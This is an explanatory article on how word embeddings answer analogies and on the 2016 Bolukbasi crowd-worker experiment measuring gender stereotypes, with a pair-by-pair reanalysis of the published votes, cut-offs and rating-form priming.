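# Testing word embeddings for gender bias with analogies rated by crowd workers

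## How word embeddings answer analogies, and what a biased answer would be

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns the numbers by analyzing which words occur near each other in a large body of text, and other programs use the vectors as a rough dictionary of meaning. By the mid-2010s, researchers were trying out embeddings in web search, sentiment analysis and CV parsing.

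In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) argued that word embeddings pick up gender stereotypes along with meaning. As part of their evidence, they used a popular embedding to generate word pairs that fit the pattern "she is to X as he is to Y" and paid crowd workers to judge which pairs reflected a stereotype. They used the share of pairs judged stereotypical as a measure of bias, and treated its fall after a correction to the embedding as evidence that the correction had worked. How well that share measures bias depends on what the software computes when it completes an analogy and on what people mean when they call the result biased.

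### How text becomes vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with the Google News embedding, a public table that gives each of 3 million words and phrases a vector of 300 numbers. The vectors come from word2vec, a method that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013).

Word2vec starts with arbitrary numbers in each word's vector and goes through the text one word at a time. Its skip-gram version uses the current word's vector to predict the words around it, up to ten places away in the 2013 experiments, then adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) describe the net effect as aligning the vectors of words that often co-occur and pushing apart those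 of unrelated words. Nobody labels the words or assigns a meaning to any of the 300 numbers in a vector. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors, even if they seldom appear together. "Surgeon" and "physician", for example, get similar vectors because they share neighbours like "hospital" and "patient".

To say how similar two vectors are, researchers usually look at the angle between them and ignore their lengths. The measure is cosine similarity:

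$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors score 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Working an analogy

An analogy query asks "A is to B as C is to ?". The idea of answering one with geometry predates word2vec by forty years. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) recounts that Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a space and that a relation is the step from one point to another. The answer to "rat is to pig as goat is to ?" is then the point reached by starting at goat and taking the same step that leads from rat to pig. The four points form a parallelogram.

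Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that when vectors are learned from text, word pairs with the same relationship have roughly the same vector difference. For example, the difference between "apple" and "apples" is close to that between "car" and "cars", and the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to that between "king" and "queen".

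An invented embedding with only two numbers per word shows the arithmetic. Let the first number be −1 for male and +1 for female, and the second −1 for common and +1 for royal:

| Word | Gender | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −1 |
| woman | +1 | −1 |
| king | −1 | +1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 |

To answer "man is to king as woman is to ?", we subtract man from king. This leaves (0, +2), because the maleness cancels and only the difference in rank remains. Adding woman, (+1, −1), gives (+1, +1), which is queen.

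In a real embedding no word sits exactly at the computed point. The software therefore rescales all vectors to length 1, computes B − A + C, takes the cosine between that result and every word in the vocabulary, and returns the word with the highest score. In symbols, with V for the vocabulary:

$$\text{answer} = \underset{w \,\in\, V \setminus \{A,\,B,\,C\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(w,\ B - A + C)$$

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this rule 3CosAdd. They also showed that, with vectors of length 1, it always picks the same word as a plainer sum:

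$$\cos(w, B) - \cos(w, A) + \cos(w, C)$$

"Queen" scores highest because it is similar to "king", similar to "woman" and not especially similar to "man". The method doesn't reason about a relation. It adds the first two similarities and subtracts the third, so one large similarity can outweigh the other two.

In an example from Levy and Goldberg, 3CosAdd answered "London is to England as Baghdad is to ?" with Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly closer to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), as it should be, since Iraq and England are both countries. But Mosul is a good deal closer to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631), and this larger difference decided the answer. Their remedy, 3CosMul, shifts all three similarities onto a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the similarities to B and C and divides by the similarity to A, so that no single term dominates so easily. On the Google analogy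 test set, 19,544 questions released with word2vec, 3CosMul raised the share of correct answers from 62.7% to 66.7%.

Those percentages show that the method is less reliable than the king-and-queen example, which is often quoted because it works, would suggest. The method misses about a third of the questions, though the scoring is strict and accepts only one exact word, so even a synonym counts as a mistake. People do not consistently follow the parallelogram rule either. Peterson and colleagues (2020), cited in the 2026 paper on the parallelogram theory, found that the rule tended to capture people's most common answers, while simple similarity better accounted for the whole spread of answers.

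### The words the software may not return

The 3CosAdd formula searches the vocabulary except for A, B and C, so an answer cannot be one of the words in the query. This restriction is the input-exclusion rule.

The word2vec paper states the rule briefly, in brackets: "we discard the input question words during this search". The rule made sense for that paper's test. Mikolov and colleagues hand-listed word pairs that share a relation, then combined them into questions, such as Athens:Greece with Oslo:Norway, or brother:sister with grandson:granddaughter. Every question expects four different words, so a repeated word is always wrong and excluding it in advance can only help. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, think the rule most likely came from this test design, together with the traditional definition of an analogy as having four distinct terms.

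The rule then spread with the software, and Nissim and colleagues found it in the original word2vec code, the widely used gensim library and the code that Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote. It does no harm in analogies about capital cities, but it makes "doctor" an impossible answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to ?"

### Why the arithmetic works at all

Word embeddings can answer analogies partly because the pattern is already in the text. Levy and Goldberg skipped the learning step and gave each word a very long vector that records how strongly the word associates with each context. Using 3CosMul, they answered 68.2% of the Google questions correctly with these vectors, slightly more than with the learned ones.

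Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory of where the pattern comes from. They treat a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, much like the toy table above, and assume that each attribute affects the word's co-occurrence with other words independently of the rest. The attributes then have multiplicative effects on how much more often two words co-occur than chance would predict, and taking the logarithm of that ratio makes the effects additive. Vectors that reproduce those logarithms satisfy king − man + woman = queen exactly. The model also explains an earlier finding that the analogy survives when researchers delete the co-occurrences of the pairs involved, such as king with queen. Karkada and colleagues solved a close approximation of word2vec exactly and found that the vectors line up with the strongest patterns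 in the same co-occurrence statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the approach to attributes that vary continuously, as with the months of the year, which fall on a circle.

If this theory is right, ordinary text should produce a consistent difference between male and female words, even without prejudice. It is less clear what the theory implies for a word like "nurse", which has no gender by definition but may well appear more often in contexts associated with one gender.

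### Where static embeddings stand now

Word2vec vectors are static, meaning that "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Contextual models, and the large language models that followed, compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word and have replaced static embeddings in most uses. The analogy test fell out of use too. Nissim and colleagues noted as early as 2019 that researchers no longer used it to evaluate contextual embeddings or to look for bias in them.

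A large language model still begins by looking up a fixed vector in a table for each token (a word or part of a word). *ICA Lens* (2026) breaks these vectors into components for Qwen 3.5 2B Base, a small current model. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" and "actress" also have a prominent component for *woman, female*, but the strongest components of "king" and "actor" represent other things, such as the letter K for "king". In this table, the female words are marked for gender and the male words are closer to a default, so the pairs are less symmetrical than the king-and-queen arithmetic suggests.

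Additive analogies also appear in newer networks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that models trained on short sequences of digits represent them so regularly that adding and subtracting whole sequences gives the right answer 99.2% of the time. Students still start with static embeddings. In the August 2026 release of the standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the chapter on embeddings comes before those on neural networks and transformers.

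### When there is no correct answer

The analogy "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ?" has one correct answer, Japan, and any other answer from the software is a mistake. Nissim and colleagues call such analogies factual.

"Man is to doctor as woman is to ?" is a different sort of question, although it looks the same. If it is about word forms, like "he is to actor as she is to ?", where the answer is "actress", then the answer is "doctor", because English has no separate everyday word for a female doctor. If it is about meaning, no single word completes it correctly. Nissim and colleagues argue that anyone who calls the returned word biased should be able to name the unbiased word that belongs in its place. For this query the obvious candidate is "doctor", which the input-exclusion rule forbids.

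The returned word can still be informative. When Nissim and colleagues ran the query on the Google News embedding, 3CosAdd returned "gynecologist". When they replaced "man" and "woman" with "he" and "she", it returned "nurse". Something in the vectors led to these words rather than the others the software could return. But neither query has a set correct answer, so somebody has to judge the result.

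Judging whether an answer is biased requires distinguishing two kinds of association. Some words, such as "brother", "queen" and "businesswoman", have a gender by definition. "Brother" lies closer to "man" than to "woman" in the embedding, and Bolukbasi and colleagues consider that entirely proper, because being male is part of what the word means. They call the remaining words, such as "nurse", "flight attendant" and "shoes", gender-neutral. A gender-neutral word may still be associated with one gender. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) makes a similar contrast between "lioness", which is female by definition, and "compassionate", which a 1974 psychological inventory lists among traits that people thought desirable in women.

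Bolukbasi and colleagues look for bias in the vectors of gender-neutral words such as "nurse". If "nurse" is not equally distant from "woman" and "man", that suggests bias. They point out that closeness to "woman" alone doesn't prove bias, since "nurse" is also fairly close to "man" because all three words refer to people.

A stereotype, unlike a leaning in an embedding, is a belief about a group that many people hold. The 2016 paper set out to show that the two often coincide, but they can also differ. Zhang and colleagues measured words in the Google News embedding against "she" and "he" and found that "surgeon" leans male while "surgeons" leans female. It is hard to think of a stereotype that would explain this difference. They also cite a survey that lists 23 types of bias in machine learning, and they consider it an open question whether the leanings in an embedding reflect social stereotypes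 in the text, a by-product of the training method, or noise.

The vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male", since it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears. Counting how often "male" and "female" precede "nurse" would suggest the opposite. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find surprising.

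### Asking the crowd

To find out whether the gender associations in the vectors matched stereotypes people recognise, Bolukbasi and colleagues used crowdsourcing (splitting a job into small tasks and paying many strangers online to do them). They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. According to a CNBC description quoted by FlowingData, its typical tasks included labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys, for a few cents each.

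The researchers had ten workers rate each analogy and, for consistency, admitted only workers based in the United States. Gender associations vary between people and cultures, so they asked the workers about stereotypes rather than bias, expecting more agreement. The ratings are evidence of what the workers think other people believe. They can confirm that a word pair matches a familiar stereotype, but they cannot explain why the embedding paired the words.

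Nobody can now ask workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same question, because Amazon permanently closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

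## The 2016 experiment: she–he word pairs rated by ten crowd workers each

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a program to generate the analogies that people would rate. It starts from only two words, "she" and "he", and searches the vocabulary for other pairs of words that differ in the same way. They did not choose queries such as "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" themselves, because a researcher who picks the word "doctor" probably already suspects what the answer will be.

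One of the five described the output in August 2016 on the research blog Social Media Collective. Some pairs were true by definition, such as sister:brother ("she is to sister as he is to brother"). Others were stereotypes, such as pink:blue, and the writer called a few blatantly sexist, among them nurse:surgeon and lovely:brilliant. The output also included oddities like pregnancy:kidney stone, and the crowd workers had to sort all these kinds of pairs.

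### How the program scores a pair

The program, called pair generation here, gives every candidate pair x:y a score:

$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\ x - y) & \text{if } \|x - y\| \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line compares the direction of the step from y to x with the direction of the step from "he" to "she". A score near 1 means the two directions are almost the same. In the toy embedding with one number for gender and one for rank, woman and man can stand in for "she" and "he". Queen − king is (+2, 0), the same direction as woman − man, so queen:king scores 1. Queen − man is (+2, +2), which changes both gender and rank, so queen:man scores 0.71.

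The condition on the right keeps the two words close together. Since every vector has length 1, the distance between two words depends only on their cosine:

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,x \cdot y = 2 - 2\cos(x, y)$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues set δ to 1, which limits the distance between x and y to 1. The cosine between them must then be at least 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees or less. Two unit vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart. In Levy and Goldberg's example, Baghdad and Mosul (cosine 0.755) would pass this test, while England and Iraq (0.153) would fail.

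Without the limit δ, the formula is useless because it picks "her" as the best partner on the "she" side for the vast majority of words. A typical word differs from "her" mainly in being much less feminine, so the difference between them lines up well with she − he. A small δ allows only near-synonyms, while a large one also allows pairs that are only vaguely related.

The authors write that a δ of 1 "often works well in practice", but they report no results for other values. NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2016, put the reviews online, and one reviewer had asked for an analysis of the setting. The setting restricts the kind of stereotype the program can find. "Nurse" can pair with "surgeon", and "softball" with "baseball", because the words in each pair are closely related. The program is unlikely to find the stereotype that women are interested in feelings and men in engines, because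 "feelings" and "engines" have little in common.

### Why they did not use 3CosAdd

There was a more obvious way to extend the standard method from single answers to whole pairs. The program could look for the x and y that come closest to completing a parallelogram with "she" and "he", by minimising

$$\|(\text{she} - \text{he}) - (x - y)\|$$

If x is fixed, this picks the same y as 3CosAdd. Bolukbasi and colleagues rejected it because, for many words x, the best y is x itself. The software excludes that answer, so it often returns a near-synonym instead. They write that in most such cases the method also produces the opposite analogy, with x and y swapped, and that the two are very unlikely to both be right.

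A little algebra shows where the near-synonyms come from. If a word is paired with itself, x − y is zero and the quantity above equals the distance between "she" and "he". Another pair does better than this only if

$$\cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\ x - y) > \frac{\|x - y\|}{2\,\|\text{she} - \text{he}\|}$$

When x and y are almost the same, the right side is close to zero, so even a very slight alignment with the gender direction is enough, while a pair that is further apart has to align much better. Pair generation removes this advantage by scoring only the direction of x − y for words within the distance limit.

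To show the difference, the authors took the first 100 pairs from each method that contained no gender-specific words. They then printed the first ten from each list that were missing from the other:

| Parallelogram method | Pair generation |
|---|---|
| petite:diminutive | petite:lanky |
| unemployment rate:jobless rate | glamorous:flashy |
| east:west | feminine:manly |
| eight:seven | nurse:surgeon |
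| seventh:sixth | registered nurse:physician |
| thousands:tens | interior designer:architect |
| tripled:doubled | volleyball:football |
| seventh inning:eighth inning | cupcakes:pizzas |
| meter hurdles:meter dash | bra:pants |
| breast cancer:cancer | bitch:bastard |

"Petite" appears in both columns. The parallelogram method pairs it with "diminutive", which means nearly the same thing, while pair generation pairs it with "lanky", a word for a different build that people use more often for men. The authors remark that most of the pairs on the left seem to have little to do with gender.

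That is a good reason to prefer the new method for finding gender associations, but it also affects what the ratings can show. The experiment used a program whose output was visibly about gender, and workers then rated how much of that output was stereotypical. The resulting percentage describes the pairs in which the embedding's gender contrast is sharpest, so it does not measure what share of all the embedding's analogies are sexist. Workers would presumably have cast far fewer stereotype votes for a list like the one on the left.

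When researchers argued about 3CosAdd on Twitter in 2019, Kai-Wei Chang replied for Bolukbasi and colleagues that they had discussed the method's flaw in their appendix and had designed a different algorithm and experiment because of it. The reply is fair about the crowd ratings, because the rated pairs came from that algorithm, pair generation.

### What the researchers still had to choose

Bolukbasi and colleagues limited the program's search to the 50,000 most frequent terms in the Google News embedding, and kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, without digits or punctuation. That left 26,377 terms, although their published list includes one capitalised pair, Mary:John. These terms make almost 348 million possible pairs. The program ranks the pairs by score and prints the highest, using each word only once on the "she" side.

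Nissim and colleagues are otherwise critical of analogies as evidence of bias, but they consider this method "much less prone to subjective choices" than ordinary analogy queries. A researcher who supplies only two words has less opportunity to build an expected answer into the question. They add that the settings can change the results substantially. When they varied δ and the number of terms, the word that the formula matched with "doctor" also changed. There is no set of correct answers against which to tune δ, and the 2016 paper gives no reason for stopping at 50,000 terms.

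The authors chose "she" and "he" as the base pair over "woman" and "man" because the pronouns are common and have fewer other meanings. "Man", for instance, can also refer to all of humanity.

Pair generation, like the input-exclusion rule, prevents a word from being matched with itself, though for a different reason. If x and y are the same word, x − y is zero and has no direction, so a pair such as doctor:doctor can never score well. The open-source toolkit Responsibly, which reimplements the method, includes a warning that this may force "fake" biased analogies. The toolkit can also run each pair through ordinary analogy queries in both directions, with the input words allowed as answers, and flag whether the same two words come back.

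The program ranks the differences it finds and prints the top of the ranking, however small those differences are, so it cannot report that a word is neutral. Even an embedding with only faint gender associations would yield 150 pairs. The evidence of stereotyping therefore has to come from the content of the pairs, which the raters judge.

### June 2016: a thousand pairs

The first ratings appeared in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a short paper for a machine-learning workshop in New York. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each of the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs, answering yes or no to whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it showed a gender stereotype.

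The paper lists 28 pairs that all ten workers called stereotypical. Many are about jobs, such as nurse:surgeon, librarian:curator, paralegal:accountant and flight attendant:pilots. Others are about sports and hobbies (figure skating:hockey, quilting:woodworking), illness (eating disorders:alcoholism) or things to buy (minivan:Hummer, cocktails:beers).

At the other end, 505 pairs received no stereotype votes. The paper lists a random dozen of them. Ladies:gentlemen and matriarch:patriarch differ in gender by definition. Heidi:Jon and Penelope Cruz:George Clooney are pairs of names. Buns:sausages is hard to classify, and servicemen:veterans puts the more male word on the "she" side. So a pair with no stereotype votes could be a good analogy or a poor one.

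The authors report overall figures of 21% stereotypical and 32% nonsensical, but it isn't clear what the 21% is a percentage of. They apply it to the workers' judgements in the text, but to the 1,000 analogies in the caption of their table. If it refers to judgements, the workers cast about 2,100 stereotype votes out of 10,000. That averages 4.2 votes for each of the 495 pairs that received any, so many of those pairs must have been rated stereotypical by only a minority of workers. If it refers to analogies, about 210 pairs counted as stereotypical, but the authors don't say how many votes a pair needed to qualify. The first reading seems more likely because it needs no unstated threshold.

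On that reading, the votes also provide a rough check on the workers. If they had ticked boxes at random, each with a 21% chance of calling any pair a stereotype, a pair would have received no votes with probability 0.79¹⁰, or about 9%, so about 95 of the 1,000 pairs would have had none. In fact, 505 had none. Unanimous votes would have been practically impossible, but there were at least 28. The workers evidently saw something in common in these pairs, though we can't tell from this check whether it was always a stereotype.

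On the same reading, the crowd workers rated the program's output as nonsense, meaning it didn't work as an analogy, in nearly a third of their judgements. The workshop paper also compares its formula for generating pairs with a variation of 3CosMul and reports that its own worked best, but gives no numbers.

### The full paper: 150 pairs

For the longer paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues cut the list to the top 150 pairs and again had ten workers judge each. Filtering out capitalised terms removed brands such as Hummer and nearly all the personal names. They describe the same two yes/no questions, although the form in their appendix has boxes to tick. This time they defined a "majority" as five or more of the ten workers, so an even split was enough.

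Bolukbasi and colleagues counted 72 of the 150 pairs as appropriate and 29 (19%) as stereotypical. The votes printed in the appendix give 29 only if at least six workers had to rate a pair as stereotypical for it to count. The researchers repeated the figure of 29 in a talk that November, again describing it as the number of pairs that a majority of workers rated as stereotypical.

The pairs that workers rated stereotypical include:

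- sewing:carpentry
- nurse:surgeon
- interior designer:architect
- softball:baseball
- cosmetics:pharmaceuticals
- giggle:chuckle

The appropriate pairs include queen:king, waitress:waiter, convent:monastery and ovarian cancer:prostate cancer. Some gender differences, like the one in the last pair, are biological, and an embedding used in medicine ought to keep them.

Some pairs fell into neither group. None of the ten workers rated pink:red appropriate, and only three called it a stereotype. Many pairs got few votes of either kind, so a low count for "appropriate" did not imply a high count for "stereotype".

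The 19% is close to the workshop's 21%, but the two figures don't confirm each other because they describe different lists, drawn from different vocabularies and perhaps counted in different ways. One NIPS reviewer described the submitted draft, which came between the two versions, as having about 200 pairs and a figure of 44.3% before debiasing, presumably the share that workers found stereotypical. Another reviewer mentioned a threshold on the score, so the draft may have cut off its list by score instead of at a fixed number of pairs. It is unclear from the reviews what else changed before publication. If the 44.3% does refer to stereotypical pairs, the share more than halved between the draft and the final paper, which suggests that it isn't a fixed property of the embedding.

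### Why ask a crowd?

Bolukbasi and colleagues justified using crowd workers on the grounds that stereotypes are shared beliefs. Whether nurse:surgeon reflects a stereotype is then a question about what people think, like whether a word is rude. Someone who grew up in the culture can usually judge this, but it can't be looked up in a dictionary or employment table. Having ten raters also let the researchers measure how biased a pair was by counting its stereotype votes, so midwife:doctor, with ten votes, counted as more biased than hairdresser:barber, with five.

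Having crowd workers rate the pairs also provided a check on the researchers, who had set out to find bias. The blog post listed lovely:brilliant among the blatantly sexist pairs, but only four of the ten workers called it a stereotype, too few to meet the paper's threshold. If the researchers had rated the pairs themselves, they would almost certainly have counted it.

The researchers used only workers in the United States, hoping to make the raters as homogeneous, and the results as reproducible, as crowdsourcing allows. Raters from several countries might disagree simply because they had grown up with different stereotypes, which would make their votes hard to interpret.

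Besides expecting more agreement, they asked about stereotypes instead of the workers' own biases because people may be more comfortable describing what their culture believes than admitting what they believe themselves. What people say about their own biases might also be unreliable. They cite Implicit Association Tests, a psychological method for detecting automatic associations, which have found links between words and gender that people don't report and may not be aware of. Someone who sincerely denies thinking of nurses as women can still recognise the stereotype.

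The paper compares its two kinds of crowd experiment to precision and recall, two measures from research on search engines. Precision is the share of a search engine's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that it finds. Rating the embedding's word pairs is like measuring precision, since it tests whether people recognise the associations that the embedding produces. The other experiment is like measuring recall. Workers came up with gendered words on their own, and the researchers then looked for the same associations in the embedding.

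For the recall experiment, workers typed ten or more words for each of four categories: male by definition, female by definition, stereotypically male and stereotypically female. The researchers kept the 50 most frequent suggestions in each category and checked whether each word was closer to "she" or "he" in the embedding. The results matched the crowd's labels for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotypical ones, compared with about 50% for guessing.

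This is arguably better evidence than the analogy ratings that the embedding's associations match familiar stereotypes, because the workers named the words without seeing any of its output. The form did give them examples, including "football" for men and "sewing" for women, and the authors later mention both words as examples of what they had asked for. But a handful of suggested words could hardly account for agreement on 89 out of 100.

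In search terms, the 19% is a kind of precision, although a perfect score here would be alarming and a low one may be welcome, since pairs like queen:king belong on the list. The experiment has no matching figure for recall. The researchers designed a questionnaire that asked workers to write their own stereotypical analogies, but the paper doesn't report how many of those the program found or missed.

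One NIPS reviewer wanted more justification for using crowd workers to supply the stereotypical and definitional words, and asked whether the same people had also judged the analogies. The reviewer thought the approach was tailored to an American audience and suggested adding raters from Western Europe, where some of the same stereotypes exist. Another reviewer thought there were too few analogies. The published experiment had 150 pairs, and all the raters were based in the United States.

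## What the published votes show, pair by pair

An appendix to the full 2016 paper lists how many of the ten workers called each word pair appropriate and how many called it a gender stereotype. Nurse:surgeon has 1 vote for appropriate and 9 for stereotype, while queen:king has 10 and 0. The list for the original embedding has 148 rows, two fewer than the 150 pairs Bolukbasi and colleagues describe, but close enough to check the headline figure of 19%.

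### Five votes or six

That figure is based on the 29 pairs that received at least six votes for being stereotypical, although the paper calls five a majority. The table below shows how many pairs reach each cut-off in the original embedding and after the researchers corrected it with hard debiasing. Percentages are out of 150.

| Stereotype votes needed | Original embedding | After hard debiasing |
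|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 38 (25%) | 13 (9%) |
| 6 or more | 29 (19%) | 9 (6%) |
| 7 or more | 21 (14%) | 7 (5%) |
| 8 or more | 15 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| 9 or more | 7 (5%) | 0 |

The 6% that the paper reports for the debiased embedding also matches a cut-off of six votes. The count of appropriate pairs matches too, though less exactly. The paper reports 72. A cut-off of five gives 73 among the printed pairs, which is already too many. A cut-off of six gives 71, and one of the two missing rows could be the 72nd.

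The researchers evidently counted a majority as more than half and described it wrongly. However, they weren't consistent. A figure in the paper gives examples of stereotypes "rated by at least 5 of the 10 crowd-workers", and one of them, hairdresser:barber, has exactly five votes, so it cannot be one of the 29.

The mistake lowered the figure for the original embedding, which would have been 25% under the paper's definition. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Nine pairs have exactly five votes and eight have exactly six, so the share is 25% with a cut-off of five and 14% with a cut-off of seven. The comparison between the two embeddings depends less on the cut-off, because the count falls by about two-thirds at five, six or seven votes.

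For the original embedding, 393 of the 1,480 judgements (27%) were stereotype votes. This share does not depend on a cut-off.

### How much ten votes can tell

Ten workers are a small sample of the people who might have rated a pair. Suppose that exactly half of all eligible workers would call some pair a stereotype. The chance that at least six of ten randomly chosen workers do so is

$$P(\text{6 or more}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{386}{1024} \approx 38\%$$

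The chance of at least five is 638/1024, or 62%. Whether such a pair counts as a stereotype is therefore close to a coin toss, and the choice between five and six decides which way the coin leans. The same calculation for other levels of opinion gives:

| Share of all workers who would say "stereotype" | Chance of 5 or more votes | Chance of 6 or more votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 37% | 17% |
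| 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 60% | 83% | 63% |
| 70% | 95% | 85% |
| 80% | 99% | 97% |

A pair can easily get six votes even if most workers would not call it a stereotype, and a pair that 60% of workers would call a stereotype misses the cut-off more than a third of the time.

These errors partly cancel when we only count pairs. If each pair's share of the ten votes were its true level of support, and ten new workers voted on every pair, the number of pairs with six or more votes would average about 31 and usually fall between 25 and 36, or roughly 17% to 24% of the list. The average is above 29 because more pairs are just below the six-vote cutoff than just above it. The calculation also assumes the votes on different pairs are independent. If the same ten people rated the whole list, the range would be wider, because a single worker who judged every pair a stereotype would add a vote to all of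 them.

Some pairs in the table mean nearly the same thing, which provides an unplanned test of how much the votes vary. Vocalist:guitarist got seven stereotype votes and vocalists:guitarists got eight. Bra:pants got five and bras:trousers got four. Salon:barbershop, from the original embedding, got four, while hair salon:barbershop, from the debiased one, got six and was therefore labeled a stereotype. Differences of one or two votes are about what we should expect from groups of ten raters, and near the cut-off they can change the label.

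A better test would be to have new workers rate the same pairs again. The more than 60 pairs that appear on both the original and the debiased lists could have provided this test, but their votes are identical on both, so the researchers must have collected one set of ratings and used it twice.

### What the workers may have meant

The rating form did not define "stereotype", so the workers had only its examples to guide them. Ten workers called midwife:doctor a stereotype. That result is easier to interpret than those in other rows, because people often assume that midwives are women and doctors are men.

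Nine workers called skirts:shorts a stereotype and none called it appropriate. In the United States mostly women wear skirts, so the workers may have been objecting to the idea that shorts are for men, or to sorting clothes by gender at all. But they objected less to handbag:briefcase, which eight called appropriate and three a stereotype, and to blouse:shirt, with six and three. Perhaps skirts:shorts seemed a worse match, and workers who disliked it marked it as a stereotype because that was the box available.

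Feminism:conservatism got eight stereotype votes. The crowd workers may have seen a stereotype that women are feminists and men are conservatives, or they may have seen the contrast between feminism and conservatism as a cliché about politics more than gender. Feminist:liberal got only five votes, and feminists:socialists four. The researchers also include "feminism" in their list of 218 words that are gender-specific by definition, along with "king" and "sister", which further complicates the interpretation.

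Four more of the 29 stereotypical pairs contain a word from that list: housewife:shopkeeper, salesperson:salesman, diva:superstar and witch:demon. The paper tests for bias in gender-neutral words, so these pairs fit its definition less cleanly than nurse:surgeon does. "Housewife" is supposed to be female, so any bias in housewife:shopkeeper must lie in "shopkeeper" being the male counterpart. In salesperson:salesman, "salesman" is male by definition and "salesperson" is neutral. Seven workers still called that pair a stereotype, but none said the same of spokespeople:spokesmen, which has the same structure.

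Workers also rated two pairs of insults differently. Whore:coward got seven votes for stereotype and none for appropriate, and the paper cites it as a common stereotype. Bitch:bastard got two votes for stereotype and eight for appropriate. Both pair an insult for a woman with one for a man, but bitch:bastard is a more familiar match. For whore:coward, some workers may have used "stereotype" to mean "offensive", or may have recognised the idea that women are insulted for their sexual behaviour and men for lacking courage.

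Hairdresser:barber got six votes for appropriate and five for stereotype. That makes 11 votes from ten workers, so at least one person chose both. This is reasonable, because barbers traditionally cut men's hair, which makes the analogy appropriate, and "hairdresser" may also call up a stereotype about who does the job. If the researchers had applied their stated cut-off of five votes, this pair and gown:blazer would each have counted in both totals.

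In the debiased list, two rows are difficult to explain as judgements about stereotypes at all:

- Ma:na got eight votes for appropriate and seven for stereotype, so at least five workers chose both. "Ma" can mean mother, but "na" is not a word for father. Perhaps the workers read it as ma:pa, although that would explain only the votes for appropriate.
- Colts:mares got six and seven. It is the wrong way round, since colts are young male horses and mares are adult females. As printed, the analogy is "she is to colts as he is to mares", which is neither appropriate nor a stereotype that anyone is likely to hold.

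Workers also seem to have overlooked the order of the words in husbands:wives, which seven of them approved even though it puts husbands on the female side. Eight called suitor:takeover bid an appropriate gender analogy, presumably without much thought, since the words are related through the business sense of "suitor", a company that wants to buy another.

Ma:na and colts:mares are two of the nine pairs that make up the 6% for the debiased embedding. Removing them would make the correction look slightly better, so this noise doesn't favour the researchers. But it shows that six stereotype votes aren't always evidence of a stereotype. In *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, a student project at Carleton College, Ellis, Polanco and colleagues recommend that future studies explicitly define what makes an analogy stereotypical.

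### The form's examples

Before voting, workers saw two examples of stereotypes, "tall : man :: short : woman" and "doctor : man :: nurse : woman". The second is almost the same as several pairs they then had to judge. Midwife:doctor got all ten votes, and nurse:surgeon, registered nurse:physician and pediatrician:orthopedic surgeon each got nine. These medical pairs are four of the seven pairs with nine or more votes.

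Examples like these can prime workers by suggesting an answer in advance. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 crowdsourced datasets and found that, on average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples followed one short word pattern. The patterns were so easy to see that workers could end up following them. In the 2016 experiment, a worker could tell which box the researchers expected just by noticing that a pair resembled doctor and nurse.

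This probably didn't create the main result. Most American workers would surely have recognised nurse:surgeon as a stereotype without help. If we drop the four medical pairs, and also petite:lanky, which resembles the example about height, 24 of the remaining 145 pairs (17%) still have six or more votes, slightly below the 19% for all 150 pairs. The examples may also have influenced workers less directly, by suggesting that any contrast between a typically female job and a typically male one counts as a stereotype. Measuring that effect would require a second group of workers who weren't shown the examples.

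The form also gave six examples of appropriate analogies, and workers rated four of them: queen:king, sister:brother, Mary:John and vagina:penis. Together these got 39 of 40 possible votes for appropriate and one for stereotype. The researchers had more or less given workers these answers, but grandmother:grandfather and aunts:uncles, which were not on the form, did just as well, so workers apparently would have rated the four pairs much the same without the examples.

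### Tick boxes and yes/no questions

The paper describes two yes/no questions, but the form in its appendix has workers "check the analogies that are stereotypes" and then, under a second heading, those that are "nonsensical". The second heading appears twice, and there is no box for "appropriate", although the vote table has a column with that name.

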